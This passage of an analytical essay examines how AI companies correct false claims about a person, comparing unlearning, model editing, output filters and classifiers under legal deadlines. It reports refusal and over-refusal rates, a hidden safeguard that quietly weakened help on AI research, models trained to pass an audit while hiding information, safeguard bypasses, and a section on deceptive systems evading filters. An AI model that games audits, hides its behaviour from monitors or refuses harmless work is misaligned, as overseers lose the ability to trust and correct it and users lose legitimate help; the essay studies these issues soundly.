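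Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Change Is Damage* that apparently removed knowledge can return during ordinary later training that has nothing to do with the deleted facts. A company might correct Marsh's case in March and undo the correction with a routine update in June. Their defence reduced such accidental recovery by an average of 9.9 percentage points, and the models also became slightly better at learning new tasks. Song and colleagues found that models with higher scores in their audit recovered forgotten facts faster, although the audit could not predict which facts would return. When they trained models to get a low score, the information became hidden from the audit, and the models later recovered more of it. So a company that trains its model to pass a particular audit can no longer rely on that audit.

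A forget set can also be too small. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports that unlearning one text does not remove all the influence of similar texts, so the accusation could remain in the model if the forget set omits a paraphrase of the blog post. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a model can often infer a removed fact from related knowledge that remains.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested unlearned models in seven languages other than English and found that only 2.95 percent of the answers leaked the forgotten information. It also warns that good scores in standard tests do not prove lasting removal.

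Some tests may also make unlearning look worse than it is. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often train an unlearned model a little further and treat any improvement on the forgotten material as proof that the model still had the knowledge. They gave the same kind of training to a model released before the test material existed. After training on questions about some fictional authors, it also did better on questions about others it had never encountered. It had no knowledge of them to recover, so it must have learned patterns in the test. Feng and colleagues conclude that current tests can both overstate and understate the success of unlearning. Song and colleagues partly avoid this problem by giving the same further training to a model that had not been trained on the fictional authors.

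How much a hidden trace matters depends on the law. A trace of GEMA's song lyrics could breach the Munich court's order against keeping them in a model. In a defamation claim, a trace matters only if the model repeats the accusation.

### An invented conviction leaves nothing to delete

Most unlearning research assumes that the unwanted information came from identifiable training data. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* notes that an unlearning request need not identify any such data, because a fact can come from records that nobody has traced. If a model makes up a criminal conviction, the training data may contain no record of it.

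In that case the forget set D_f is empty, D_r is the same as D, and retraining produces another model from the same text. The model that generated the false conviction already meets the formal definition of exact unlearning. A retrained model would be about as likely to generate a false conviction for Marsh, though the crime might be different.

Engineers could run gradient ascent or NPO on the model's false answer to make it less likely, but this wouldn't train the model to stop guessing, so it might produce a false accusation of theft instead. Model editing is awkward too, because an edit replaces one answer with another, and Marsh has no real conviction to put in place of the false one.

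Training the model to say that it has no information is still the better fix. Song and colleagues found that this method left facts fully accessible inside the model, which counts against using it to erase them. But if the model was only guessing about the conviction, there is no stored fact to erase. The training examples should also include obscure people the model does have good information about, or it may start withholding accurate answers.

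If the model confused Marsh with the accountant, training it on documents that clearly describe both women would make more sense than unlearning. Unlearning is the natural choice when the information is true and comes from known documents, for example if Marsh had a real conviction from decades ago and a legal right to have it erased. In that case, it would be a shortcoming if a hidden trace of the conviction remained in the model after unlearning.

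If the company cannot tell which case it faces, combining abstention training with accurate documents is probably the safest guess, because neither depends on finding the source.

### 48 hours, one month and six months

The following table gives estimates of what a large AI company could do for Marsh within three legal time limits, assuming it accepts her complaint on the first day. No company has published how long it takes to correct a single false statement in a model's weights.

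| Method | 48 hours | One month | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | No | No | Barely, if training starts almost at once |
| Further training | A rushed update with few tests | Yes as a special update; often too late for a scheduled one | Yes |
| Model editing | The edit itself, with few tests | Yes, with some risk of hidden damage | Yes, with time for broader tests |
| Machine unlearning | The computation, with few tests | Yes, if the company can identify what to forget | Yes, with new checks after later updates |

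The American and British 48-hour deadlines cover intimate images, so they would not apply to a written accusation against Marsh. If a similar deadline did apply, the company could probably edit or further train the model in time. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers contain the accusation, the company would need about 30,000 independent answers without it (0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05), which it could generate in hours. But those answers would cover only the questions its staff had thought of, and two days would leave little time to check whether the change had caused problems elsewhere.

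A faulty filter for Marsh's name affects conversations about people with that name, while a faulty change to the weights can affect every user. OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made its model excessively flattering, even though it had tested the update.

Short deadlines also make it harder to combine requests. *FIT to Forget* found that removing a set of texts all at once with gradient ascent did little harm, while 25 successive requests were enough to cause a rapid decline. A company that had to change its weights every 48 hours might make about 180 changes a year, compared with 12 if it had a month for each batch. It could instead return to the original weights each time and apply all the requests so far together, but it would then have to do a larger job and run a full set of tests every two days.

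A company normally has one month to reply to a request under the GDPR. That is probably enough time for a special round of further training, or for an edit with reasonable tests. OpenAI told Olejnik and Schrems that correction was impossible, but a company could now at least make a particular false answer much less likely within a month.

Scheduled updates often come too late to meet a one-month deadline. Suppose a company updates its model every 75 days, roughly OpenAI's pace for GPT-4o, and needs corrections two weeks before each release. It could then meet the deadline only for complaints that arrive between 14 and 30 days before a release. If complaints arrive evenly over time, that is 16 days out of every 75, or about one complaint in five. The company could correct the model in time for every complaint if it had the three months that the GDPR allows for complex or numerous requests.

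OpenAI requested **six months** in the GEMA case, without success. Epoch AI's examples of training times for large models range from 89 to 133 days. If post-training, tests and release take another four to eight weeks, which is a guess, the total is about four to six months. To meet the deadline, the company would have to start almost immediately, and a complaint that arrived after a training run had begun would usually have to wait for the next one. Retraining could be worth the wait for a memorised blog post. If the model made up Marsh's conviction, six months of retraining on the same text would achieve less than a few weeks of training it to say that it doesn't know.

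## What does correcting only the output do to safety?

A company that blocks the accusation against Ellen Marsh on the first day can use the next few weeks to train its model to answer that it has no information about her record, or it can close the complaint and leave the block in place for years. At first, users would see no difference between the two approaches.

Journalists and researchers have documented some of the drawbacks of blocking. Others are plausible arguments that nobody seems to have tested.

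### An accusation that came back after three days

Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, reported on criminal trials for decades. According to heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, Microsoft's chatbot Copilot described him as a child molester, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a man who cheated widows. Those descriptions fit defendants in cases he had covered. Copilot also gave out his address and telephone number.

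After a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared but later returned. Futurism quoted Bernklau as saying that the deletion "only lasted three days" and that Copilot then seemed to have blocked his name completely. Microsoft is not known to have explained what it changed, so the first correction may not have been a filter, but it did not fix the fault. Bernklau's articles were accurate, and as heise points out, giving them to Copilot as sources would not have stopped it confusing the reporter with the defendants.

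A fault can also reappear when someone words a question differently. In January 2026 the Guardian found that Google's AI Overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity, which could lead ill people to think they were healthy. Google removed the summaries for the searches the newspaper had flagged, but Android Authority reported that slightly different searches still produced them. According to TechBriefly (2026), TechCrunch tried the reported variations several hours after the Guardian's story appeared and got no summaries. Google may have widened the block, which would show that a company can close a gap within hours, though a newspaper had to find this one first. The summaries may also have stopped for another reason.

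There is less evidence for other languages. A rule that matches the letters of a name would probably miss the same name in Greek or Arabic script, but we know of no published test of ChatGPT's name filter in a different alphabet.

### Different protection for the same model

The uneven coverage of output filters is well documented. ChatGPT's name filter did not cover OpenAI's developer interface, so a parent using a homework app built on that interface could receive an accusation that OpenAI had blocked in ChatGPT.

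However, a company can run an output control on every channel it hosts. Anthropic did so with Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026 with several classifiers, smaller AI systems that check whether a request or reply is harmful. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the classifiers screened prompts in both Anthropic's apps and its developer interface. In the apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged prompts instead. Developers received a refusal unless they had switched on the same fallback.

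Downloadable weights are harder to protect, as the Gemma case showed. Anyone who runs the model can also download a safety classifier, such as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), and run it alongside, but they can choose not to.

### Namesakes and interrupted sessions

ChatGPT's filter blocked replies about anyone who shared a filtered name. Ars Technica guessed that hundreds or even thousands of people are called David Mayer. None of them is known to have reported a serious loss, and most would probably have found the error annoying rather than harmful. The error would matter more if a hospital or an employer used the chatbot to process lists of names.

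The person who complained can lose out too, as Hood did, since a chatbot that blocks Bernklau's name can't tell anyone about his journalism.

A blocked name can also interrupt other people's work. Riley Goodside, an engineer at the data company Scale AI, placed "David Mayer" in an image where a user would hardly notice it, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. Ars Technica suggested that a website owner could add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it. No one is known to have used the trick to cause harm, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 855*, an entry in a public register of AI failures, refers only to "potential adversarial vulnerabilities". The risk would be greater for a chatbot that works through hundreds of documents unattended, because nobody would be there to restart it.

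Much of this damage came from ChatGPT ending the conversation when the filter matched. It could have left out a sentence and continued. The fallback in Anthropic's apps is less disruptive because the user still gets an answer from another model.

### Rules that outsiders cannot check

OpenAI has not published its list of blocked names or its reasons for choosing them. Jonathan Turley told 404 Media that he did not know why his name caused an error. The mistaken block on "David Mayer" shows that a wrong rule can stay in a widely used product until the public happens to notice it.

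Techdirt argues that blocking names is "hardly sustainable, scalable or (importantly), sensible". Software can check a reply against thousands of names in an instant, but it is harder to keep track of why each name is on the list and whether the reason still holds. Once a company replaces the model that generated the accusation against Marsh, the filter may no longer prevent anything, but it still cuts off replies about the chess club. It is unknown whether OpenAI has many such leftover rules.

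The company has a good reason to keep such a list private. If it published the list, anyone could see that Marsh had complained and might wonder what about. Without publishing it, the company could still tell users when a rule has stopped a reply, tell Marsh that her name is on the list, and let a regulator inspect the list.

Anthropic briefly used a hidden control in Fable 5. The model's 319-page system card disclosed that it would give less effective help with some work on building advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic and that, unlike the limits on biology and cybersecurity, it was "not visible to the user". A researcher could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, after an outcry, Anthropic apologised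 the day after the launch and promised to send flagged requests visibly to Opus 4.8.

On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding a safeguard from users. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false alarms. The company concluded that hiding it had been "the wrong tradeoff". Its reasoning suggests that a company in a hurry will be tempted to hide its rules as well as filter outputs.

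Output controls can be much easier to audit than a secret list. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a classifier with training data built around detailed written rules, pairing harmful examples with similar harmless ones. Its developers can trace a mistake to a particular rule and add examples there. An auditor who had the rules could check what the classifier was supposed to block.

### When nobody reports the fault any more

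If a filter stops the chatbot from calling Marsh a fraudster, parents have nothing to complain about, and engineers have less reason to look for the blog post or the mix-up with the accountant. This worry is reasonable, but no published case shows a filter causing engineers to miss the source of an error. In the closest case, Meta's Joel Kaplan admitted that the fix for Robby Starbuck had left the underlying problem in place, but he did not say that the fix had hidden it.

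There is better evidence that outsiders lose information. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent testers struggled to measure Fable 5. The testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 55.56 percent when Vals AI counted refusals as failures and 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions instead. Neither figure shows how well Fable 5 would have done if it had answered every question. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, testers had to search separate logs to find out which model had answered.

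Anthropic can presumably test its own model with the classifiers off, so the people best placed to fix a fault can still see it. A filter can even help them. If a classifier looks for accusations against Marsh and the company records each match, engineers can see how often the model still generates them and after which questions. A name filter's log is much less useful because it mixes the accusations with every harmless mention of her.

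To keep records of this kind, a company must store conversations, which has drawbacks. Anthropic kept all prompts and replies to Fable 5 for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because it did not want Anthropic to store the private questions.

### Advantages over changing the weights

An output filter doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't cause the hidden damage that model editing and unlearning sometimes do. If a filter for Marsh's name misfires, the company can switch it off in minutes, and the model will be the same as before.

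A fixed rule is also easy to test in one sense, because it gives the same result every time and an engineer can confirm that it works by running a few replies through it. But testing whether a filter catches all the ways a model might accuse Marsh of a crime is about as hard as testing whether a retrained model avoids them.

A classifier takes longer to build than a fixed rule, but Anthropic trained and deployed one in less than three weeks. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on the model. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports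 that the classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases and that US government researchers considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The quick correction inconvenienced users because the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the extra blocking may have added little protection against this particular technique.

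### Measured results for classifiers

The best measurements of refusals and running costs come from a classifier system that is meant to stop AI models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an improvement on the one Anthropic introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The older system checked the user's request and the model's reply separately. It could miss a reply that looked harmless on its own but not alongside the request, so the newer system reads them together.

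It works in two stages. A linear probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal signals, scores every conversation as the model writes. The model computes those signals anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 signals in each, it needs about 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the conversation too, and the system combines their scores:

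z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The researchers tried four designs. They paid people to look for attacks, and counted an attack as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. "Added cost" in the table compares each design's computing needs with the older system's.

| Design | Added cost (older system = 100) | High-risk attacks found per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused (percent) |
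|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073 |
| Request and reply read together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038 |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| Two stages, with the probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

The final design needs much less extra computing than the older system. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the older system added 23 percent. If that figure still holds, the final design adds less than 1 percent.

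The improvement in security is less certain. Testers found one high-risk attack in about 198,000 attempts on the final design, compared with two and five on the two middle designs, which faced more attempts. With counts this small, one more discovery would have doubled the final design's rate. Experts outside the paid programme also found ways to get past the two-stage design when it lacked the probe. Their methods worked on all the questions but took substantial effort and automated tools.

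Cunningham and colleagues ran their final design on real traffic for a month in a shadow test, where its decisions did not affect users. It would have refused one query in 2,000 (0.05 percent). That figure includes justified refusals, so the rate of wrongful ones must be lower. They contrast it with 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older system refused only 0.073 percent, so most of the apparent improvement may come from different traffic or settings.

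A low average refusal rate can also hide a heavy burden on a few people. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Claude models responded to biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8 percent of the toxins and 37.6 percent of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 with 76.4 and 6.6 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 with none of the toxins and almost none of the harmless sequences. It is unclear whether the models or separate classifiers refused. Refusing more than a third of harmless sequences would make Sonnet 5 nearly useless to a biologist for this task, even if other users rarely saw refusals. Similarly, a filter that blocks the name "Ellen Marsh" would affect a tiny fraction of all conversations but every conversation about a person with that name.

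### Why a classifier can't simply replace a name filter

Unlike a name filter, a classifier sorts text by its meaning, so it could let through a reply about the chess club and still catch a reworded accusation. This makes it the better tool for most purposes, including dealing with many of the problems that rewording causes.

But a classifier can't determine from a sentence alone whether it is true. "Ellen Marsh was convicted of fraud" is false about the teacher and true about the accountant, so the system would have to look up reliable information about the right person. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, by contrast, are dangerous whether or not the person asking has a good reason, and a classifier can learn to recognise them. The low refusal rates for weapons classifiers are therefore a poor guide to how well a defamation classifier would work.

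A company could hold back any criminal accusation against a private person unless a reliable source supported it. This would protect people who have never complained, which a name list cannot do. It would also suppress some true statements, and there are no known measurements of how many.

### Temporary blocks and permanent ones

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and planned to narrow the block later. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. The company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. On 7 August, about two months after the launch, Anthropic announced that the new version cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. Users could now get Fable 5's help with laboratory results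 and symptoms.

Anthropic kept blocking requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design because it still considers them useful for both medicine and weapons. It plans to give verified researchers access by another route.

The biology block became narrower because many paying customers wanted it to. Few people would notice a block on a schoolteacher's name, so there is much less pressure to review it.

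A company can make up for the lack of pressure by giving each name rule an expiry date. When it trains a new model, it can test the model with the filter off, asking about Marsh in thousands of different ways. If the model no longer makes the accusation, the company can remove the rule. If it still does, the company has found a fault that the filter was hiding.

### Do these lessons apply to dangerous capabilities?

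They apply in part. In both cases a filter acts quickly and doesn't damage the model, but it gives no protection once someone has the weights.

Dangerous knowledge in a model, unlike the false claim about Marsh, is often accurate and useful. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. If a developer removed everything about toxins from a model's weights, medical researchers would lose that knowledge too. With an output control, a company can give different people different access. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards, and Anthropic reserves Mythos 5 for trusted partners. Nobody needs the claim about Marsh, so there is no similar reason to keep it in the weights.

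Filters for dangerous capabilities also face people determined to get past them. Someone seeking help with a weapon may try for weeks, and one detailed answer could be all they need. A parent who asks about a teacher isn't trying to defeat a filter, so covering the ordinary ways of phrasing the accusation may be enough for Marsh.

Developers therefore combine several defences. Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests, runs classifiers during conversations and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. Suppose training stops nine out of ten harmful requests, and a classifier stops nine out of ten of the rest. Only one in 100 gets through if the two fail independently, but a trick that gets past one may well get past the other. Layers therefore add the most protection when they rely on different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier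 agreed with each other less than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier caught more attacks than either alone.

The same principle supports combining a filter for Marsh with later training. The filter would catch some accusations that the training failed to prevent, and the training would help where the filter doesn't run.

### Do they apply to misaligned behaviour?

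The comparison is weakest for misaligned behaviour, such as an AI system deceiving its users or working around their instructions. A false claim about Marsh may be an isolated error, but deception in one conversation may be a sign of a broader tendency that affects the system's behaviour elsewhere, including actions that no text filter checks. A company that only blocks the deceptive sentence doesn't investigate whether the system has that tendency.

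Changing the weights doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Anthropic's experiments on blackmail showed that training a model on cases like the test can improve its test results without improving its behaviour in general. A shallow correction in the weights may be worse than a filter, because the company can switch a filter off to see what the model would have done.

A misaligned system might also learn to avoid whatever triggers the filter. A model that produces the accusation against Marsh isn't trying to get it past a name rule, but a system that was trying to escape notice could benefit from a filter that responds the same way every time. The classifier measurements described here all used human attackers, so they don't show how well classifiers work against a model that is trying to evade them.

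## Is the law the cause, and would other remedies produce deeper fixes?

If legal deadlines make companies correct outputs first, a company without a deadline should be more willing to start with the model. Three episodes at OpenAI and xAI allow a rough test. In each, users or employees noticed a fault, and no law is known to have set a deadline for correcting it.

### A flattering model

OpenAI finished releasing its flattering version of GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday OpenAI realized something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, which had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. An employee called this change "our first fix" in a post quoted by Willison. On Monday the company began returning users to the previous version.

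The new instruction did not address the cause, which lay in training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. None of its pre-launch tests specifically measured flattery.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, promised to refine the company's training as well as its prompts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), published 101 days after the company began restoring the old version, reports new tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, and new training on examples that would normally make a model agree too readily. It also reports that the rate of sycophancy on prompts designed to provoke it fell from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent. So a model-level correction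 followed without any legal duty, but it took more than three months.

OpenAI could go back to a better version, but there may be no earlier version without an error about Ellen Marsh. The new training reached only people who used the new model. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after some paying users asked for it. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it kept the model available to developers for the time being.

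### Grok's instructions

xAI had three public failures with Grok between February and July 2025, and instructions played a part in all of them, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* In February, xAI withdrew an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In May, after what xAI called an unauthorised change to the prompt, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball. xAI promised to publish its prompts and to review changes to them.

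Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed a software update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and that Grok's replies stopped the following evening. xAI deleted the posts, removed the code responsible and published a new prompt. In its apology, quoted in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts*, xAI said the update had been active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model".

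If that is right, xAI fixed the cause without changing the weights. The explanation suited xAI, since it made the model itself look sound. But there is independent evidence that Grok's instructions strongly affect its answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the newspaper asked Grok 41 political questions through the developer interface, using the system prompts from different periods, and found that xAI's changes had favoured conservative talking points.

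Grok 4, released on 9 July, had a related retrieval fault. When someone asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI again changed the prompt, telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them (Willison, 2025). xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably because the first wording had not covered that case.

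Musk had wanted a much deeper change even before the July posts because he disliked Grok's answers. In June he proposed using the next Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retraining on the result, as quoted in Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025).

Six weeks after the July posts, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) still described instructions in the system prompt as the "primary safeguard" against dishonesty, political bias and similar tendencies. By November the company had turned to training, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest and less sycophantic reduced both problems. Yet Grok 4.1 was sycophantic in 19 to 23 percent of tests, depending on its settings, compared with 7 percent for Grok 4. Its dishonesty rate was 46 to 49 percent, up from 43. Perhaps the new model would have scored even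 worse without the training, but correcting a model through training doesn't necessarily produce a better result than using an instruction.

The July episode involved some legal pressure. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content on 9 July over alleged insults to President Erdoğan and others, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Grok's replies had already stopped the evening before, so the order can't have caused that first step.

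### The goblins

The third episode had trivial stakes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 and rose again with later models.

OpenAI found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. A reward meant to encourage that personality had favoured answers that mentioned creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets the company examined. In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data.

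By then GPT-5.5 was already in training and had picked up the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction against it in Codex, its programming tool. Nobody had a legal claim over the goblins, but the company still used an output-layer correction until it could train another model.

### Comparing the cases

The table sets these episodes beside earlier ones.

| Case | Deadline | First correction | Speed | Later change to the weights |
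|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | None | Instruction, then the earlier version | Hours; about a day | Yes, in GPT-5 |
| Grok's July posts | None known | Faulty update reversed, replies paused | About a day | Training on honesty and sycophancy by November, with no stated link |
| Goblins in GPT-5.5 | None | Instruction in Codex | Soon after testing began | Rewards and data changed for later training |
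| Google's liver-test summaries | None known | Summaries removed for some searches | Soon after the press report | None known |
| Jonathan Turley | None known | Name block | Unknown | None known |
| Brian Hood | 28 days, set by his lawyers | Error message | Probably a few weeks | None known |
| Gemma | One week, set by a senator | Removal from one website | About a day | None known |

Companies made a quick correction first whether or not they had a deadline. Engineers ordinarily stop the harm before they look for the cause. OpenAI did not begin by retraining its model when flattery affected millions of people, so it probably would not have done so for Hood even if his lawyers had set no date.

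The cases differ more in what happened afterwards. OpenAI changed its training after flattery and mentions of goblins appeared in a great many conversations, but it is not known to have done so for any named person. Cost explains this well, because one change to the rewards improves the product for everyone, while a correction for Marsh helps her and a few parents.

Technical difficulty is also part of the explanation. 404 Media's *Why did Grok start talking about white genocide* quotes Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, as saying that fixing one false fact in a model would be "pretty time-consuming and technically difficult". A company can change a model's general behavior by rewarding better answers, but correcting one fact about Marsh may need a more precise change. This explanation was stronger in 2023, because engineers can now make a particular answer much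 less likely within weeks.

Companies also have commercial reasons to reduce false statements in general. OpenAI promoted GPT-5 by saying that, with web search on, its answers were about 45 percent less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. Such improvements may protect people like Marsh better than any individual correction, though an average over typical questions doesn't show how often a model still invents convictions for obscure people.

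The law probably has more effect on whether a company responds to one person at all, and on when it can stop. Holmen got a template answer when he complained by himself, while Hood's lawyers got a correction or at least an error message. Once the accusation no longer appears, most of the duties that apply to chatbots give the company little reason to do more. Data protection law may require further work, but no regulator is known to have enforced such a requirement.

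The comparison is rough because OpenAI and xAI chose what to publish about their own corrections, and a fault that affects everyone's conversations is a different problem from a false claim about one teacher. Turley's case best isolates the effect of a deadline, because he complained about the same kind of falsehood as Hood, set no deadline, and apparently got the same block. But OpenAI may still have added that block to avoid a lawsuit.

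### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a company considers only corrections that it can finish before the deadline, and picks the one with the lowest expected cost over a year:

total cost = c + p × n

where c is the cost of making and running the correction, p the expected penalty each time the accusation returns, and n the expected number of returns. All the numbers in the following example are invented, and the 48-hour duty is an imaginary one that covers text.

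| Correction for Marsh | Ready in | c | n | 48-hour duty, p = 0 | One-month duty, p = €500 | Injunction, p = €20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for her name with "fraud" | 1 day | €1,000 | 4 | €1,000 | €3,000 | €81,000 |
| Block on every reply with her name | 1 day | €4,000 | 0.1 | €4,000 | €4,050 | €6,000 |
| Special round of training | 25 days | €40,000 | 0.5 | Too late | €40,250 | €50,000, plus any returns before it is ready |

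The company chooses the narrow filter under both the 48-hour and one-month duties, even though the one-month duty gives it time to train the model. The filter is still available and cheaper than training, so a longer deadline alone doesn't change the company's choice here.

The injunction does change the choice, but only from a narrow filter to a broad block. The block mainly harms other people named Ellen Marsh, and c includes little of that harm.

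If the legal duty applied to the model's weights, neither filter would satisfy it. The company would have to pay for the training if it had a month to comply, or withdraw the model if it had only 48 hours. The deadline matters once filters are not enough, which is why OpenAI asked the Munich court for six months in the GEMA case.

Many similar complaints can also make training worthwhile. If 15 people complained about invented convictions at about the same time, and one round of training taught the model to admit ignorance about all of them, the training would cost €43,750 under the one-month duty, compared with €45,000 for 15 narrow filters. With 15 injunctions, the training would cost €190,000 and name blocks €90,000, because the training lets more accusations through. If engineers could make training as dependable as a name block, with 0.1 returns per person, its cost would fall to €70,000,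 less than that of the name blocks. A heavy penalty for recurrence therefore discourages training while it is unreliable, but may encourage it once it becomes dependable.

Real companies also care about their reputation and whether their product works, and they can combine corrections. The model shows only what legal incentives would do by themselves.

### Block first, then train

A law could require both steps, first a filter or other restriction and then a correction to the model. The complaint noyb filed for Holmen comes closest to asking for this. It requests restricted use of his data during the investigation and a corrected model at the end. China's regulator once drafted a rule that required companies to apply a filter first and gave them three months for further training, but it dropped the deadline.

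The idea of tying the second step to the company's next training run is inferred from what OpenAI did about the goblins; no regulator is known to have proposed it. This could make the second step much cheaper. In the invented example, adding Marsh's correction to an update the company is already preparing might cost €2,000 instead of €40,000. Meanwhile, the filter would protect Marsh in products that run it. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause of the goblins, so the rule would have to refer to the first run that starts after her complaint.

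This would still risk changing the model's behavior in other cases. OpenAI rewarded mentions of creatures only under the "Nerdy" personality, yet during training they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. A correction that taught a model to say nothing about Marsh's record might likewise make it evasive about other teachers, even when it has the correct information. Testing each correction separately would not be enough either. In the flattery case, several changes looked beneficial individually and may have caused trouble only in combination.

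A grace period tied to a repair plan could help where the law applies to the model's weights. The Munich court refused OpenAI's request for more time, but another court could suspend an order as long as the company meets fixed dates for finding the cause, training a new model and testing it. This too is an inference, and nobody is known to have proposed it for AI models. Money can compensate songwriters for a delay more easily than it can compensate Marsh for months of false accusations. In a case like hers, the suspension should cover only the change to the weights, and the company should block the accusation from the first day.

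### Tests that the company does not control

A plan is only useful if someone can check the result. The Munich court in the AI Overviews case expected Google to compare a disputed summary with its sources after a complaint. Grünecker advises companies to be able to trace outputs to their sources, investigate substantiated complaints and correct or suppress errors. It thinks the emerging European rules favour "managed responsibility" over treating the company as a publisher. None of this requires a company to check whether a later model repeats the accusation.

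After the flattery episode, OpenAI voluntarily added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat problems such as hallucination as reasons to stop a launch. A law could require a company to turn each accepted complaint into test questions and run them on every later model with the filter off. These tests would show if an update had undone a correction. This proposal is an inference from OpenAI's practice.

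The company should not write all the questions itself. xAI discovered in November 2025 that the refusal results in its previous model cards covered only English prompts, although the test set included several other languages. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published under the company's new name, gives a sycophancy rate of 0.04 percent, but this comes from an internal test, so it can't be compared with the 19 to 23 percent that xAI reported for Grok 4.1. A regulator could keep some questions secret and reuse them each year, replacing any that leaked.

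### Records and investigations

xAI's decision to publish its prompts shows what public records can do. Willison could quote the exact sentence the company added after a fault, and the New York Times could test old instructions again. OpenAI went a step further with the goblins and published a command that starts Codex without the instruction against them. Anyone can use it to see how the model behaves when nobody tells it to leave out the goblins.

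A public record of name blocks would extend these practices, though this is again an inference. Publishing Marsh's name beside the accusation, or letting anyone switch off her filter, would repeat the harm. A company could instead publish how many blocks it runs, why it added them and when it will review them, and give the names to a regulator. This would show whether temporary blocks were becoming permanent, but it would not prove that the company had corrected any model.

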